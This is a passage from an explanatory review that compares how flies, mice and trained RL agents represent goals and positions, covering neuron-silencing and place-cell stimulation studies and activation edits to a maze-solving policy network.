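
A fly can also form such a memory from experience. In another test by Mussells Pires and colleagues, air blew for 30 seconds from a fixed direction in the fly's virtual world, and the fly walked into the wind. The researchers then stopped the air and made the bar jump by 180°. Flies typically turned back towards where the wind had come from. When the researchers silenced the EPG neurons, flies still walked into the wind while it blew, but they did not keep to its direction afterwards. Flies evidently need the heading signal to remember the wind's direction,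 or to act on that memory, but not to walk into a wind that is still blowing.

Impairing only about ten of the 24 PFL3 cells had a smaller effect. The flies kept to between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six wind directions than control flies did, which is roughly the loss the team's model predicted.

### Smell, memory and a goal signal that changes

In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) tracked the FC2 signal while flies followed a virtual corridor of cider-vinegar smell, which attracts them. The flies walked in the dark, with a steady wind as their only outside cue to direction. They followed one edge of the corridor rather than staying inside it. They entered, left within seconds, wandered in clean air and came back.

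The researchers recorded both signals in six flies. After the first 20 entries, they periodically shifted the corridor 3 mm away while a fly was returning, so that it was less likely to find the edge again by accident. While the fly was inside the smell and just after it left, the FC2 bump matched its heading. The bump then moved to the direction of the corridor's edge several seconds before the fly turned that way, as expected if this goal signal guides the turn. Silencing the FC2 neurons made successful returns less common.

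Siliciano and colleagues also removed the corridor altogether while the flies were outside it, a test similar to a water maze probe trial. The flies, which had been following a slanted or straight corridor, kept walking in the direction that had previously brought them back, in some cases for hundreds of millimetres. They did not search around the place where they had last encountered the smell. Siliciano and colleagues conclude that the flies had stored a direction but not a position.

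The 2018 agent may have circled because it kept overshooting a stored place, which a fly that stores only a direction cannot do. The shape of a failed search may therefore be better evidence of what the animal or agent has stored than of whether it expects a reward.

New experience could change the stored direction. When the researchers replayed a sequence of smells that a fly had encountered earlier, regardless of where the fly walked, its preference for the old direction soon faded. In another test, flies received the smell whenever they happened to walk in a new direction. After one such session, they were better at following a corridor that required walking in that direction.

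In this respect the fly's memory is more like a belief than the 2018 goal code is. Misleading encounters with the smell weakened the fly's preference, but when the corridor vanished and the fly found no smell at all, the preference largely persisted over the two minutes that the researchers followed. The agent's goal code shares this limit, since it also stayed the same after a failed search.

Siliciano and colleagues propose that flies remember two directions, one for entering the smell and one for leaving it, and that the FC2 neurons signal whichever is the current target. The flies' behaviour fits a model built this way, but the researchers have not found where the two memories are stored.

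### Place cells and a reward site in mice

Fiete and colleagues proposed in 2008 to shift an animal's position signal and see whether the animal behaved as if it were somewhere else. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, came close to this in mice, using place cells instead of grid cells. Each mouse ran along a 2 m virtual track with its head held still. To earn sugar water, it had to wait three seconds in a reward zone between 160 and 179 cm and lick at least three times there. The trial ended if the mouse licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the far wall.

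In each session the researchers first recorded which cells were active where. They then chose one set of cells to activate with light for about a second whenever the mouse passed the 105 cm mark:

| Cells activated at 105 cm | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | The mouse licked more at once, before it had reached the reward zone |
| Place cells for a start zone between 21 and 49 cm | The mouse more often ran on past the reward zone |
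| Cells with no place field | No detectable change in licking |

On average, only about 15 of the reward-zone cells responded to the light. More cells responded in the control sessions with non-place cells, so extra activity in the hippocampus alone did not cause the effects.

The results are easiest to explain if the light changed where the mouse thought it was. A mouse that thinks it is in the reward zone should lick, and one that thinks it is near the start should keep running. The idea that the light made the mouse want or expect sugar water fits the early licking but does not explain why activating start-zone cells made it run too far. Robinson and colleagues also favour a change in the mouse's sense of position as the explanation for running too far. They suggest that, in some trials, the mouse was tracking its own progress and the light set this estimate back.

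The light only partly shifted the mouse's sense of position back to the start zone, perhaps because the mouse could see the patterns along the track. The middle of the start zone is about 125 cm before the reward zone, so a mouse at 105 cm that thought it was in the middle of the start zone would expect the reward zone at about 230 cm, beyond the end of the track. Yet in some trials the mice still stopped in the reward zone, although they failed to lick in time.

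The place cells might instead have triggered learned movements, with reward-zone cells prompting licks and start-zone cells prompting running. The mouse would not need to believe it was in either zone. The timing is some evidence against this explanation for the start-zone cells, because the light came on at 105 cm and had gone off well before the mouse overran the reward zone. Confusion alone is also unlikely to fully explain the results, since the two sets of place cells had opposite effects on how long mice spent beyond the reward zone.

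The track limits what the experiment can show about goals because it has only one reward site and one route to it. A mouse would lick early whether it was wrong about its own position or about the reward's location. A second reward site would help distinguish these errors, since a mouse that was wrong about its own position should misjudge its distance from both sites, whereas one that was wrong about a single site's location should still find the other.

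The mice also learned from repeated edits. At first, activating the reward-zone cells made them slow down during the light. In later trials they slowed down before reaching the point where the light came on, as if they expected it. After these sessions, they licked less in the true reward zone than before. Many place cells had also shifted their fields, including cells that the light had not activated. The effects of an edit in a living brain can therefore outlast the edit itself. The 2018 team avoided such permanent changes by freezing the agent's weights.

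### Attaching a reward to a place during sleep

De Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway whose activation is rewarding, whenever a chosen place cell fired in sleeping animals. After waking, the animals were more likely to visit the area where that cell normally fired, according to Robinson and colleagues.

The experiment changed where the animals went when they were awake, but it need not have changed where they thought they were. The place kept its usual signal and gained a link with reward. In that sense, the experiment is closer than Robinson's to replacing the goal code. It also leaves the same question open, because the animal might have falsely remembered a reward there, expected one in future, or simply been drawn to the place. Robinson and colleagues add that the stimulation probably rewarded activity in many brain areas, since other neurons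 tend to fire together with the place cell, so the effect may not be due to that cell alone.

Another difficulty is that place cells signal more than place. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded place cells in rats navigating to a goal on a maze with many choice points. A cell's activity depended on which way the rat was going as well as where it was. Each cell's preferred directions converged on a point, and these points clustered near the goal. When the researchers moved the goal, the points moved towards the new one. Activating such a cell could therefore affect a rat's estimate of its own position, its sense of where the goal is, or both.

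In 2019, Boccara and colleagues and Butler and colleagues each reported that remembered goals or rewards can also distort animals' grid maps. The 2018 agent was simpler in this respect because its designers kept reward from training the position network directly and gave the goal a separate input.

### A goal signal that researchers had to find

The 2018 team knew where the goal code was because they had built the input that received it. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) instead searched for a goal signal inside a network that others had already trained. The network controls a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. It has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and at every step it receives an image of the whole maze, including the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes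 goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

To find the signal, the researchers gave the network two images of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and looked at which internal activity changed. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the image. Eleven of these visibly tracked the cheese. In one of them, channel 55, positive numbers appeared where the cheese was and moved when the researchers moved the cheese.

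The researchers then set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in channel 55, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, although the cheese was not there. This worked reliably for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. In some mazes, the mouse was hard to redirect at all. The researchers had not measured the pattern quantitatively.

The success was probably uneven because the network gives the cheese more weight near its old training location. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the mouse's choices in 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more, using only mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse took the cheese in 69.1% of them, and the model predicted its choice correctly in 83.3%. The strongest of the model's four predictors was the cheese's distance from the top-right corner. A signal can therefore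 specify a place without making the agent go there, because the rest of the network determines how strongly the agent responds. The 2018 agent had less reason to develop such a bias, since its goals moved around the arena during training.

To check what the channels contained, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity from another random maze. The mouse's behaviour stayed roughly the same if the cheese was at the same coordinates in both mazes, and changed considerably if the coordinates differed. This suggests that the channels mainly pass on the cheese's location. The 2018 replacement suggests the same about the goal code.

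The researchers describe their edits as changing the network's goals while it runs, but some of their results also fit a change in what the network detects in the maze. When they subtracted the difference between the network's activity with cheese and its activity without it, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. The same difference worked in a second maze if the cheese was in the same or nearly the same place, but usually failed otherwise. Adding the difference when the cheese was already visible had little effect. These results fit the idea that the difference represented roughly "there is cheese here". The match is imperfect, because after the subtraction the mouse sometimes behaved differently than in a maze with no cheese.

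Setting a value in channel 55 could act as a false sighting of cheese or as a new destination. So it is again unclear whether the edit changes a belief or a target, even though this network has no memory for storing past goals.

Unlike the 2018 agent, the mouse had somewhere else to go. When the researchers removed the cheese signal, it usually headed for the top-right corner, although they had edited nothing specific to the corner. This resembles the proposed test with food and water, in which changing the stored place of one reward sends the agent to the other. But the resemblance is limited, because the network might head for the corner by default and turn aside only when the cheese signal is strong. The researchers would need to vary the value of each destination to show that the network weighs one against the other.

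### Places that look like the goal

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied agents with a built-in goal input, like the 2018 agent, but changed the codes of other places instead of the goal's code.

These agents learn without rewards. One network learns a code ψ(s) for each state *s*, which in a maze is a position. Another learns a code φ(s, a) for taking action *a* in that state, and training makes this code resemble the codes of the states that tend to follow. The agent prefers actions for which φ(s, a) is most similar to the goal's code, ψ(g). If φ(s, a) equals the average code of the states that follow, the agent acts as though it were trying to collect as much as possible of

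Σₜ γᵗ ψ(sₜ)·ψ(g)

This has the same form as a discounted sum of rewards. Each place counts as rewarding to the extent that its code resembles the goal's, whether or not the goal is there.

Suppose γ is 0.99, the real goal is 30 steps away, and a patch of floor with the same code is 10 steps away. All codes have length one, so the similarity is 1 in both places. Suppose also that it is 0 everywhere else. Going to the patch and staying there is worth 0.99¹⁰/0.01 ≈ 90, while doing the same at the goal is worth 0.99³⁰/0.01 ≈ 74, so the agent should go to the patch.

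The experiments broadly support this. At several points in training, the researchers started the agent closer to the goal than usual. It went to the nearest region whose codes resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. In a maze of four rooms, they gave a patch in the top-right room the same code as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often, and frequently detoured to the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave every place in one room the opposite of the goal's code, −ψ(g), the agent avoided that room and found other ways to the goal.

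Banino and colleagues changed the goal code to match the code of an ordinary place, while Bastankhah and colleagues changed the codes of ordinary places to match the goal code. In both cases, the agent went where the two codes matched. The destination therefore depends on both the goal code and how the agent encodes the places it could go to.

Bastankhah and colleagues describe the similarity between a place's code and the goal's code both as an implicit reward and as the agent's beliefs about where the goal is. The way the codes change during learning gives some support to the second description. At first, almost every place has a code similar to the goal's. When the agent explores a region and does not find the goal, training makes the codes there less similar, and the agent moves on to other regions. Once it has found the goal, the codes along the successful route tend to become more similar.

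The team also gave a simplified version of the agent a random goal code that belonged to no place in the maze. The codes of all four rooms began close to this imaginary goal, and each moved away from it as the agent visited that room. The agent was in effect ruling out the rooms one by one, a response to failed searches that the 2018 agent's goal code could not show.

But the agents in the 2025 study ruled places out by learning, which changed the places' codes over many episodes, while the 2018 agent's weights were frozen during its single run. When Bastankhah and colleagues fixed the code of the false patch, learning could no longer make the patch less attractive, and the agent kept returning. Because fixing the code blocked the change through which evidence would normally have had its effect, the agent's persistence did not show that it was indifferent to evidence.
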